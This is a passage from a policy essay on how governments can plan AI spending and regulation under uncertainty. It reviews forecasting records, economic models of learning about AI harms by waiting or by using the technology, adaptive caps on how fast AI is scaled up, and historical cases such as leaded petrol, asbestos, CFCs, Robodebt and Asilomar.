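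The same panel's median date for AGI was 2050, assuming that it arrives this century. Other forecasters expect something similar much sooner. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. The forecasters who wrote the update all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the forecaster with the earliest dates gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

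Some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from definitions. The panel counts a system as AGI only if it is on sale, it costs no more than five times as much as human labour, and a majority of the panel agrees that it is AGI. But definitions are unlikely to explain a gap of twenty years. The group publishes some of its predictions and checks them later, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, so its record will become easier to judge. Revising a forecast when new evidence arrives is good practice, but it means that a government planning a supercomputer in 2026 could see the forecasts behind the plan change before construction began.

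### Test scores and social effects

The successful forecasts were mostly about capability, meaning what a model can do on a defined test by a certain date. Running the test shows whether the forecaster was right. Forecasts about society are rarely so easy to check. Even after a decade of monthly job figures, economists may disagree about how many of the lost jobs AI caused, much as they already disagree about the missing 1.5 million.

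Forecasts of social effects can also change the outcomes they predict. If a government believes a prediction of mass unemployment and pays for a large training programme, unemployment may stay low. The prediction will then look wrong, even if unemployment would have risen without the programme. A forecast of a model's score on a mathematics test is much less likely to affect the outcome in this way.

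In the 2022 tournament, people who saw great danger for humanity by 2100 were about as accurate on the short-term questions as people who saw little. Only 38 questions had been settled, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed. But so far, a good record on short-term questions gives no reason to trust someone's predictions about the end of the century.

Forecasters are now asking more questions about society that will have clear answers. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, covers a survey in which a panel predicted what share of new employees at 15 large technology companies in 2030 will have at most a year's experience. The median expert expected the share to stay near its current low level. In a few years, the answers to such questions will show who understood the job market, though not why it changed.

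### What follows for officials

Some people conclude that teaching officials about AI would change little. They argue that specialists disagree about growth by a factor of more than a hundred and about catastrophe by almost as much as is possible, so a minister who took the same courses would only add another opinion. The tournament gives this view some support, because across all subjects, experts answering questions in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters with no special training in them. If this view is right, the money for teaching officials might do more good if it were spent on research.

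This argument treats foresight as the only reason to learn about AI. Officials who cannot know which future will arrive can still learn which futures informed people take seriously, set up ways to notice which one is arriving, and avoid commitments that make sense in only one of them. Bengio and colleagues recommend planning for several scenarios, and use four from the OECD for progress up to 2030:

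- Progress stalls after 2025, as the speed of passenger aircraft did around 1960.
- It slows, as the discovery of antibiotics did after the 1960s.
- It continues at its recent pace, as computer chips did for decades.
- It accelerates until AI matches or surpasses people at mental work.

The models of 2026 have made the first scenario very hard to defend. An official who saw the list of scenarios in February could have crossed that one off by autumn without predicting anything.

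Policymakers can also rely on measurements in place of some forecasts. American law extends unemployment benefits automatically when a state's unemployment rate passes certain thresholds, so nobody has to forecast the recession. A legislature could similarly approve retraining money now that becomes available if employment in occupations exposed to AI falls by a set amount, but it would need better data first. Bengio and colleagues point out that figures on which occupations use AI are scarce, especially outside the United States, and Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data.

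Specialists who disagree about the future may still agree on a response. Nearly 72% of the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey supported retraining for workers whose jobs are at risk, while only 14% supported a job guarantee. They expected retraining to add about 2.8 million Americans to the workforce by 2030 in the rapid scenario, but gave it only a 10% chance of becoming policy. Bengio and colleagues warn that studies of retraining have found mixed results, so the economists may be too hopeful, but the economists did not see a lack of foresight as the main obstacle.

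The second view is persuasive for gradual, measurable changes, such as a fall in hiring. It is less helpful for loss of control, which might give little usable warning. Estimates of that risk range from almost zero to almost certain, which gives officials little guidance. A calculation like Jones's is more useful there, because officials can work out how large the risk would have to be to justify a precaution without choosing between Yampolskiy and the sceptics.

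## Whether waiting or using teaches more about harm

If nobody can foresee AI's effects over decades, governments will have to discover them along the way. Supporters of early investment tend to rely on learning by doing, which means finding out about a technology's harms by using it at scale. People who want assessment first rely on learning by waiting, which means finding out about those harms through time and study, without wider use. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as believing that the only appropriate way to address AI's risks is to "ship product and learn".

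Three economic models show how much the right policy depends on whether people learn more about AI's harms by waiting or by using it. The models rely on guessed inputs, and they are about how fast to adopt AI or how to regulate it, not how to spend a budget. They are still useful because anyone can change one assumption and see whether the recommendation changes.

### Harm that comes to light with time

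In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) imagine an economy with many sectors. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows whether the new technology will lead to a disaster, such as mass unemployment or a wave of AI-aided cyberattacks. If it does, every sector using the technology suffers damage, and some of them cannot switch back.

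Society learns about the danger only as time passes. Each year without a disaster makes one look less likely, by the same amount whether one sector has adopted the technology or all of them have. Waiting therefore means giving up some output, but it doesn't slow learning. The best plan is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add riskier ones as confidence grows.

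In symbols, let μ be the believed probability that the technology will cause a disaster, and λ the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if it is coming at all. As long as nothing happens, the belief falls at the rate

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

A sector should adopt the technology if the damage it would suffer is below a threshold L, given by

(L − α)/(ρ − gₙ) = (α − e^(−q))/(μλη) − e^(−q)/(ρ − gₒ)

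Here α measures how well the new technology suits the sector, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. The new and old technologies improve at yearly rates gₙ and gₒ. The gap in quality between them is q, so e^(−q) is the old technology's quality as a fraction of the new one's. The probability that a sector cannot switch back is η, so μλη is the yearly chance that a disaster arrives and leaves the sector stuck. The first term on the right is the gain from adopting, divided by that chance. A bigger gain or a smaller risk raises the threshold, so more sectors adopt.

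In their example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance of disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average, and that half of the adopting sectors could not switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The discount rate is 4%, and the old technology improves by 2% a year. Under these assumptions, the estimated chance of a disaster falls to 13% after ten years without one, 8% after twenty and 3% after forty.

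If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, it should reach every sector after about 40 years, but if it improves by 3.8%, that should take almost 60. At year 40, the threshold is 4.1 for the slower technology and 2.2 for the faster one, so about 78% of sectors should be using the slower technology and only 30% the faster one.

In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. First, damage grows with the technology's abilities, as it would if a more capable AI system also wrote more convincing disinformation. Second, rapid growth makes the distant future count for more. Damage that starts at 1 a year and grows with the technology forever has a present value of about 71 for the slower technology and 500 for the faster one. The future benefits are also larger, but a short delay hardly reduces them, whereas a sector stuck in a disaster loses them permanently.

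The delay comes late in the process. Under the formula, the faster technology starts to spread in about year 9, compared with year 18 for the slower one, because the faster one is worth having sooner. The slower one overtakes it only after year 22. Both start no better than the old technology, so waiting at first gives up very little. A government would give up much more by waiting to use a tool that already beats the old method by a wide margin.

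The paradox is also sensitive to the discount rate. The faster technology's growth rate of 3.8% is very close to the 4% discount rate, and the model breaks down if the two meet. With a 5% discount rate and everything else unchanged, the faster technology reaches every sector after about 32 years and the slower one after about 36, reversing the order. Economists disagree about discount rates by more than one percentage point. The paradox also depends on large damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that where a disaster would cost a sector less than the technology brings in, faster growth calls for faster adoption.

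Their case for regulation is stronger. A company that expects to bear only part of the damage will adopt a technology too early at any discount rate. In one of their examples, a company's own loss is the square root of society's, so it loses 2 when society loses 4. The slower technology then reaches every sector more than a decade too soon.

### Harm that comes to light with use

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, objects to the assumption that society can learn about a technology's harms just by waiting. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he calls this "lab learning" and compares it with a case in which harms appear only when people use the technology. In that case, a society that waits ten years to learn whether AI damages schooling will know no more at the end than at the start.

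Gans's model has two periods. In the first, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI. If AI is harmful, the chance of noticing the harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so half adoption gives a 50% chance and full adoption makes it certain. In the second period, the planner stops using AI if harm has appeared and stopping is possible. If no harm has appeared, the planner adopts AI fully if the odds are good enough.

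Let x be the share adopted in the first period, b the benefit of full adoption for one period, d the damage if AI is harmful, and μ the probability that it is. The discount factor δ says how much the second period counts compared with the first. If adoption is reversible and the odds favour adopting when no harm has appeared, the expected value is

V = x(b − μd) + δ[(1 − μx)b − μ(1 − x)d]

Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage 4, the discount factor 0.9 and the chance of harm 20%. AI then brings an expected gain of 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2 per period, and the formula reduces to V = 0.18 + 0.74x. V rises with x, so the planner should adopt fully, for a total of 0.92. Most of that comes from learning, since a planner who adopted fully in both periods without learning anything would get 0.38.

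Learning by doing can justify adopting AI even when the first period carries an expected loss. Without learning, this planner should refuse AI once the chance of harm exceeds 25%. If the planner can learn from using AI and reverse the adoption, the limit rises to (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), or about 39%, because what the planner learns in the first period improves later choices.

If adoption is irreversible, a planner who discovers harm cannot reduce the share that has already adopted. This subtracts δμx²(d − b) from the value, which in the example becomes V = 0.18 + 0.74x − 0.54x². The share is squared because wider adoption makes discovering harm more likely and leaves more of the economy stuck with it. The best choice is to adopt about 69% in the first period, for a value of 0.43. Irreversibility makes an optimistic planner more cautious, but a pessimistic one may still adopt. With a 27% chance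 of harm, a planner who could learn nothing would refuse AI, while one who learns by doing should adopt about 45%.

The formulas in the January 2024 draft would give 61% for the reversible limit and 94% for the partial adoption, but neither figure follows from the draft's objective. The main conclusions do not depend on these figures, and Gans repeated those conclusions in the journal *Economic Policy* in 2025.

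Now suppose that study alone has a 50% chance of revealing the harm, however much people use AI. If adoption is irreversible, V = 0.45 − 0.07x. The planner should wait, because waiting yields 0.45 and adopting everything at once yields 0.38.

| | Use reveals harm | Study reveals harm half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption is reversible | Adopt fully (0.92) | Adopt fully (0.65) |
| Adoption is irreversible | Adopt 69% (0.43) | Wait (0.45) |

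If adoption is reversible, the planner should go ahead, whether learning about harm comes from using AI or from waiting. The source of learning matters only when adoption is irreversible, and then the two best plans are worth nearly the same. At least with these numbers, making adoption reversible adds more value than finding out which kind of learning applies.

A study also has to be good enough to change the decision. If its chance of revealing harm is below about 37%, the planner should adopt fully at once. Adoption cannot be undone, so any later findings are useless. Above that threshold, each extra ten percentage points adds 0.054 to the value of waiting. This is a reason to spend much more on strong assessments of irreversible projects and not to pay for weak ones.

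### Trials on a small scale

Whether waiting or using teaches more depends on the harm. A laboratory can find out whether a model will help someone make a weapon without releasing the model. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, names misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. These harms depend on how millions of people respond to AI and to one another. A laboratory could show that a chatbot writes good essays, but not what homework teachers will set two years later.

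Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology before it is widespread. That is reasonable for fraud, since one early case is enough to reveal the method, but much less so for effects on wages. They also accept that early adoption might help society learn, and suggest further work on experiments in a few sectors.

A trial is a compromise between waiting and widespread use, and its value depends on how many users it needs. In Gans's model, information grows in proportion to adoption, so a trial covering 5% of the economy has only a 5% chance of exposing harm. Guerreiro and colleagues assume instead that the first users provide the most information. In one version of their formula, if a trial on 10% of the population were certain to produce information, a trial on 2.5% would have a 50% chance of doing so.

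Such a trial would change the best choice in Gans's example. If adoption is irreversible but a trial covering a tenth of the economy is certain to reveal any harm, the planner should run the trial and then decide about the rest. This plan has a value of 0.69, compared with 0.43 for learning by wide use and 0.45 for waiting for a study. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), a newspaper-style commentary, also recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people can identify harms while they can still limit the damage.

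Guerreiro and colleagues think a regulator should require such trials because developers tend to be more optimistic than everyone else about their own products. A tax on expected harm would not solve this, since the regulator does not know what each developer believes and so cannot predict how it will respond. Under their proposal, the regulator first decides whether a developer may release a system immediately or must test it on a limited group. After the test, the regulator approves wider release or withdraws the system. Developers sometimes limit a release voluntarily, as when Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model to selected users in April 2026 to learn about its risks.

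The EU's AI Act already requires every member state to set up a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) describes how the act combines these sandboxes with compulsory reporting and regular reviews of the law, so that regulators can adjust the rules as they learn. Financial regulators have run sandboxes since 2015, and more than 50 now do. But a sandbox that admits a few dozen companies for a year will mostly catch quick, local problems, such as a lending tool that treats some customers unfairly.

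### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning from use with learning from waiting. In its model, a company decides each period how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale back down. The company is inclined to go too fast because it cares less than society does about the harm, or gains more than its share if things go well. It may also know things that the regulator does not.

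The regulator could tax the company, cap the technology's scale or use a more elaborate scheme. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy that does best for society under the worst combination of what the company knows and what it wants. They find that a cap on how far the technology can scale up in each period achieves this, provided the regulator revises the cap as evidence arrives.

To set the cap, the regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. In symbols, it chooses the scale ℓ̄ₜ for each period t to maximise

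E[Σ βᵗ⁻¹ V(μₜ, ℓₜ)]

where ℓₜ is the scale in period t, μₜ the current probability that the technology is beneficial, V society's expected payoff in that period and β the discount factor. E stands for the average over everything the regulator might learn, and the scale can never fall from one period to the next. The company may then choose any scale up to ℓ̄ₜ without paying a tax, but may not exceed it.

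The proof has two parts. First, no policy can guarantee a better result than the regulator's own plan, because the company might know no more than the regulator. Second, the cap does at least as well as that plan whatever the company knows. A company that goes slower than the cap allows must have a reason, such as a fault it has found in its own tests. Since the company is keener than society to press ahead, anything bad enough to slow it down would worry society even more. Its private knowledge can therefore only improve on the regulator's plan.

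Suppose a benefits agency lets a supplier's system decide up to 10% of claims in the first year. The agency raises the cap to 30% in the second year if appeals go well and leaves it at 10% if they go badly. A supplier that discovers a fault might choose to stop at 6%. The agency would benefit even if it did not know about the fault, which helps officials who understand less than their suppliers do.

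Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among the policies with the best worst-case outcome, this cap is the only one a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. A more complicated scheme might look just as good at the start, but the regulator would later want to rewrite it, and companies would expect that. The result builds on their *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), which considered only learning by doing and made a similar case for quotas that adapt. In the newer model, slowing down also gives researchers time to develop safeguards.

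The argument fails if a company is less eager than society. A speed limit on interpretability research, which companies underfund, would slow work that is already too slow. The model also leaves open who should set the limit, at what level, and how to enforce it. A cap on the abilities of an AI model inside a private laboratory would be harder to check than a cap on the share of benefit claims.

Koh and Sanguanmoo think that, in hindsight, the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause was premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling them up has taught people a great deal. The learning is a stronger reason than the lack of harm, since people would most likely have seen three years without serious harm even if a disaster were coming. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, three such years lower the chance of disaster only from 20% to about 18%.

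### Reversible and irreversible public spending

These models need some care when applied to public money, because Acemoglu and Lensman's planner sets the pace for a whole economy, while a finance ministry sets a budget that may hardly affect that pace. If an American subsidy pays for data centres that companies would have built anyway, it neither speeds up learning by doing nor gives up the benefits of waiting. The models fit best where the government itself uses AI, or where its money creates something that would not otherwise exist. In those cases, officials can ask whether they could reverse the spending and whether it would teach them anything about harm.

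| Spending | Can the government take it back? | What it teaches about harm |
|---|---|---|
| Research grant | Yes, when the term ends, but not the published results | A good deal if it pays for studies of AI's effects |
| Computing subsidy | New awards can stop; firms may stay tied to a supplier | Little, unless recipients have to report problems |
| Data centre | The money is gone, though the machines have other uses | Little by itself, but independent testers can use it |
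| Testing institute | Yes, easily | Harms that show up in a laboratory |
| Public service that relies on AI | Hardly, once the staff who did the work have left | The most about effects on ordinary people |

The last row shows the main difficulty. Using an AI system to decide thousands of disability claims will reveal mistakes that no laboratory test would find, but by the time the agency understands them, it may be unable to run the service without the system. The American plan to move military tasks permanently to AI once automation succeeds would deliberately give up the option to reverse the change.

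An agency can pay to keep a system reversible, for instance by retaining experienced staff. Gans's example gives a rough idea of what this is worth. When use reveals harm, a reversible system is worth 0.92 and an irreversible one 0.43. If full use for one period brings €100 million in benefits, a government facing the same odds should be willing to pay up to about €49 million for reversibility. This suggests that some of the cost of duplicate staff, which officials often treat as waste, is insurance.

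The size of a project is a poor guide to how much caution it needs. A government can decline to renew a €5 million grant, but if the grant paid for an open-weight model, thousands of people may already have copies that the government can't recall. A data centre is a large and permanent expense, but it commits the government to little as long as the machines can be rented to weather forecasters if the AI plans go wrong.

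Public money can also make it easier to reverse other people's adoption of AI. Gans points out that a regulator who discovers harm needs an alternative to switch to, but companies concentrate on a few AI designs because the market rewards quick results. By the time a harm appears, the alternatives may be too far behind. Gans therefore suggests funding designs that companies neglect. Officials would only have to keep more than one design in development, without picking the winner. The Japanese Fifth Generation project might have adapted better if it had funded some work on neural networks alongside its logic machines.

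The models can also help in judging spending on assessment, such as funding for a testing institute, which raises the chance of finding harm before wide use. In Gans's irreversible case, raising that chance from 50% to 80% adds 0.16 to the value of waiting, or €16 million for every €100 million that a period of full use would bring. The gain disappears if the agency has already signed a contract it cannot leave.

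### Rivals, misread signals and late harms

All three models have one decision-maker in charge of safety, so they don't cover a rival country that continues while others wait. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing companies that can race or slow down while safety research advances at a fixed pace. If the leading company's technology gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. As in the earlier example of two rival states, both race when the danger is low, while a high danger favours restraint even without a treaty. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

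This gives some support to the view that restraint could survive competition, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China. But restraint requires each side to see what the other is doing. If companies can hide new abilities until release, one that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds, and a joint slowdown becomes harder to sustain. That strengthens the case for spending on verification, since a government that waits alone may learn about the technology only after its rival has deployed it.

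The models also assume that decision-makers recognise harm when it appears. Officials may not, as the dispute over AI's part in the missing white-collar jobs suggests. In Gans's example with irreversible adoption, if officials notice a visible harm only half the time, the best first-period share rises from 69% to 87% and its value drops to 0.38, barely more than if they learned nothing.

In the model, officials who are worse at recognizing harm surprisingly adopt more AI, because holding back helps only if they use the time to learn. A government that delays without collecting data gets the drawbacks of waiting and none of the knowledge. Britain came close to a similar mistake with early use when it ran many AI trials but nobody brought their lessons together. Better recognition of harm is valuable whether governments learn by waiting or by using AI, so advocates of early use and of early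 assessment should both want to fund it.

Fast adoption can also cause harm, even if everyone knows exactly what the technology does. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models workers who lose their jobs to AI and need retraining, when training centres have limited places. AI eventually replaces the same number of jobs in every scenario. In the model, if adoption goes from 10% to 90% of its final level in 4.4 years instead of 14.6, the share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good rises from 8% to 26%, because the queue for retraining grows and some workers give up.

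In Levy Yeyati's main scenario, rapid adoption has to raise productivity by 7.2% to make up for this loss. In the scenario with the most training capacity, the figure is only 3.4%. A government that wants to learn quickly by using AI could therefore reduce the loss by paying for more instructors first. None of the three models of learning includes this loss, so they probably make fast adoption look somewhat better than it is.

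Harms that appear late are the hardest to account for in any of these models. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a disaster is as likely to arrive in the first year as in the twentieth, so each year without one is reassuring. But if a harm cannot appear before year 15, for example because it affects children who grew up with AI tutors, ten years without it provide no evidence about it. Each of the two periods in Gans's model could last a decade, but a government that waits a decade for its first results will already have made most of its decisions. Guerreiro and colleagues allow for a gap between short-run and long-run effects, so a trial in their model reduces uncertainty without removing it.

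Koh and Sanguanmoo's model can include a harm that appears only after a technology has been widely used for a long time. A small trial would not reveal it, however many years it ran, and neither would the first year of a rapid national launch. Officials who suspect such a harm can slow the expansion and keep collecting data, but they would have to do so for much longer than most grants, contracts or governments last.

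## Earlier technologies adopted before their effects were known

The models of waiting and using rely on guessed inputs. The histories of past technologies contain real dates and costs, and critics of AI spending often cite these technologies as warnings. The lessons depend on when the first credible warning came, who had the knowledge, what part the state played, how long correction took and what the harm cost.

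### Leaded petrol

In December 1921 researchers at General Motors discovered that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped engines from knocking, a fault in which fuel burns unevenly and wastes power. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) describes warnings that several scientists sent the company, including one that called the compound "a creeping and malicious poison". In 1922 the US Public Health Service asked whether the compound might endanger the public. Thomas Midgley, who led the research, replied that the company had considered the problem seriously but had no experimental data. Sales began in February 1923.

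In October 1924 workers who made the gasoline additive tetraethyl lead at a New Jersey refinery began to hallucinate, and five died within a week. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales. The federal government's tests of exhaust fumes on animals had suggested little danger to the public, but the contract for the tests let General Motors control the results and when they were released. Henderson (1925), a Yale physiologist who had refused to study the additive on the company's terms, wrote a letter urging an official inquiry because New York's public health council had in effect approved sales.

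The Surgeon General called a conference in Washington for 20 May 1925 to determine whether leaded petrol raised a public health question, according to the title of the official record, the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a conference* (1925). More than 100 people attended the one-day meeting. Frank Howard of Standard Oil called the lead additive "a gift from heaven" and, like his partners at General Motors, said that nothing could replace it. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading expert on industrial poisons, replied that there were plenty of alternatives. Kovarik found company documents showing that General Motors had been studying one of them, ethyl alcohol, since 1916.

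Six medical experts then had about seven months to investigate. They reviewed tests on garage and petrol station workers in two Ohio cities, and reported in January 1926 that there were "no good grounds" for a ban for the time being. They also warned that wider use might create new hazards and that longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and said the research must continue. Independent research stalled for about forty years. For most of that time the leading authority on the subject was Robert Kehoe, medical director of the company that sold the additive.

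Kehoe argued that lead was harmless below a threshold, which he put at 60 micrograms per decilitre of blood for children. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* cites American screening programmes from 1972 to 1975 in which 2% of children had more than 80, above even the industry's limit, though old paint probably caused many of these cases. American refiners had removed nearly all the lead from petrol by 1986, and Congress banned the rest in road fuel from 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

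McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points to lead, an average of 2.6 each and 5.9 for those born between 1966 and 1970. The researchers used blood tests from about 11,600 children since 1976, estimated earlier lead levels from petrol sales, and converted each level into the IQ loss that other researchers associate with it.

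Some of that lead came from paint and pipes, so petrol did not cause the whole loss. The IQ figures also rest on a disputed analysis of seven earlier studies. Ernhart, who had contributed data to the analysis, objected in *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children* (2006) that the researchers used the blood measurement most strongly linked to IQ and may not have controlled well enough for parents' intelligence and home life. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues replied in *Lead and IQ in Children* (2006) that the whole team, which then included Ernhart, had agreed on this choice beforehand. Agreeing in advance to use the strongest link still favours a large estimate. But even a quarter of McFarland and colleagues' total would be more than 200 million points.

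### Asbestos and CFCs

Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, warned in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers. Under a microscope, the particles looked sharp and jagged. In 1930 two government researchers, Edward Merewether and Charles Price, reported that about a quarter of the 363 asbestos workers they examined had scarred lungs. The government introduced dust rules for asbestos factories the next year, but the rules did not protect the builders and shipyard workers who handled the finished material. In a 2001 review of the case, David Gee and Morris Greenberg counted only two prosecutions under the rules by 1968.

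Public bodies kept buying asbestos for warships, schools and council housing. Britain banned the blue and brown types in 1985 and the white type in 1999, 101 years after Deane's warning. Cancers caused by asbestos take decades to develop, so the bans have been slow to save lives. Britain's safety regulator still attributes more than 5,000 deaths a year to asbestos.

Midgley, who had championed leaded petrol, also helped invent chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928. These gases seemed much safer than the poisonous and flammable chemicals they replaced in refrigerators. As late as 1973, James Lovelock, the first scientist to measure CFCs across the Atlantic, wrote that they posed no conceivable hazard. In June 1974, two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, showed how CFCs could break down high in the atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light.

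The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. They noticed it because the survey had been measuring ozone at the same base since the 1950s. Governments agreed to cut CFC production in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, 13 years after the first warning and before researchers had settled what caused the Antarctic loss. Rich countries ended almost all production by 1996. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the protocol and its later amendments will prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer in Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

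Governments acted faster on CFCs than on asbestos, even though Merewether and Price had examined patients and Molina and Rowland had only a chemical theory. Restricting CFCs was easier because only a few companies made them, and DuPont, the largest, could expect to sell the substitutes. Spray-can makers could also change propellant without redesigning much else. Asbestos, by contrast, had become part of millions of buildings, and many of its makers had no other product.

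### Light-water reactors and lock-in

In the petrol, asbestos and CFC cases, companies sold a product and the state allowed it. Governments paid for the first nuclear reactors themselves. The economist Robin Cowan examined the consequences in "Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in" (1990). Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Engineers in the 1950s also had designs that were cooled by gas or used heavy water, which absorbs fewer neutrons than ordinary water.

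The US Navy chose light water because it needed a reactor that would fit in a submarine. *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme* explains that ordinary water absorbs neutrons, so the reactor needs enriched uranium and a fairly small core. Neither was a drawback for a navy with access to enriched fuel, but a power station on land does not need to be compact. NREL, a US government energy laboratory, compared reactor programmes and described the commercial light-water reactor as largely an outgrowth of the submarine programme.

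President Eisenhower wanted to demonstrate peaceful nuclear power quickly, and the navy's light-water design was the furthest along, so a station of that type opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. The government subsidised similar stations at home and in Europe. In the 1960s two American manufacturers sold more of them at fixed prices, losing money in the hope of winning a large market. By the end of the decade even France had given up its own gas-cooled design.

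A small example shows how a head start can decide the outcome. Suppose the first water-cooled plant and the first gas-cooled plant would each cost $100 million. Builders learn from experience, so every water-cooled plant makes the next one $4 million cheaper, down to a minimum of $70 million. Every gas-cooled plant would make the next one $6 million cheaper, down to $50 million, but nobody knows this yet. The navy pays for three water-cooled plants.

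1. The first commercial buyer can have a water-cooled plant for $88 million or a gas-cooled one for $100 million, and chooses the cheaper.
2. That order reduces the price of the next water-cooled plant to $84 million. The gas-cooled price stays at $100 million, because nobody has built one.
3. After five commercial orders a water-cooled plant costs $70 million, and every later buyer makes the same choice.

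Each buyer has decided sensibly, but in the long run buyers pay $20 million more per plant than they would have with the other design. Changing course also becomes more expensive. Just after the navy's three plants, a government could have made the gas-cooled design competitive with $18 million in subsidies, $12 million for the first plant and $6 million for the second. Once water-cooled plants cost $70 million, it would have to spend $90 million over five plants and would not recover the money until the twelfth.

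In the real case, nobody knows whether the losing designs were better. Cowan thought some of them might have been, and a later assessment in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International supports his view that light water was not an obvious choice and won largely for non-technical reasons. Britain's experience suggests that gas-cooled reactors were not better. Britain persisted with them, and the first of its advanced type, ordered in 1965, did not supply electricity until 1983. Canada's heavy-water reactors, however, worked well. The example therefore shows that subsidies can make one design dominant before anyone has compared the alternatives fairly, but not that the dominant design was a bad one.

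### Automated welfare decisions

The closest precedents for public spending on AI are automated systems that governments ran themselves. Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for benefit overpayments. Its software divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported while claiming.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half. The software would average the earnings to A$1,000 a fortnight over the whole year and flag the claimant for hiding income. The claimant would then have to find old payslips to prove otherwise. Previously, staff had usually checked such mismatches with employers.

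The scheme did not use advanced AI, and discovering its error did not require foresight. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law, according to a 2023 report by Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission on the scheme. Ministers approved the scheme in 2015 without a change in the law, and it ran until November 2019. Holmes called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". A federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Two mothers told the commission that their sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. In 2025 the government agreed to pay A$475 million in compensation on top of an earlier settlement.

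The Dutch tax authority began using a self-learning model in 2013 to choose which childcare benefit applications its staff should check. One of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and the Dutch privacy regulator later ruled this use of citizenship unlawful and discriminatory. The authority also applied the benefit law on an all-or-nothing basis, so a parent who had received €10,000 but could not document a €300 payment might have to return all of it.

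Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, warned in a March 2017 memo that the authority had acted wrongly in one large group of cases and should compensate the parents. Managers did not act on the memo, and the national ombudsman criticised the authority that August. In its December 2020 report, "Unprecedented Injustice", the parliamentary committee that investigated the scandal blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned a month later, and the authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Much of the harm came from harsh law, so a model that ignored nationality would have spared some families and probably ruined others.

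### Two cases where caution came first

In July 1974 a group of scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments in genetic engineering, in which researchers move genes from one organism to another. The group feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. The following February about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most work could resume under precautions matched to the risk. For riskier experiments, researchers would use sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside.

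The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into rules in 1976 and could enforce them by withdrawing grants. The agency began relaxing the rules in 1978, as researchers gained experience without an accident, and within a few years most experiments were exempt. The delay gave researchers time to learn, and it was short enough that American regulators approved insulin from engineered bacteria in 1982.

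Asilomar also had limits. Nearly all the participants were scientists, and they left out biological weapons while the Soviet Union was starting a secret programme to make them with genetic engineering. No laboratory disaster followed, but this does not show that the precautions prevented one, because the bacteria may never have been very dangerous.

The other case is the American supersonic airliner. The government launched the project in 1963 and paid most of the development costs. In 1964 it tested public reaction by flying military jets over Oklahoma City, causing more than 1,200 sonic booms in six months. About a quarter of the residents said they could not learn to live with the noise. In 1969 a panel under the physicist Richard Garwin advised President Nixon to end the project, but the White House kept the advice private and continued the work.

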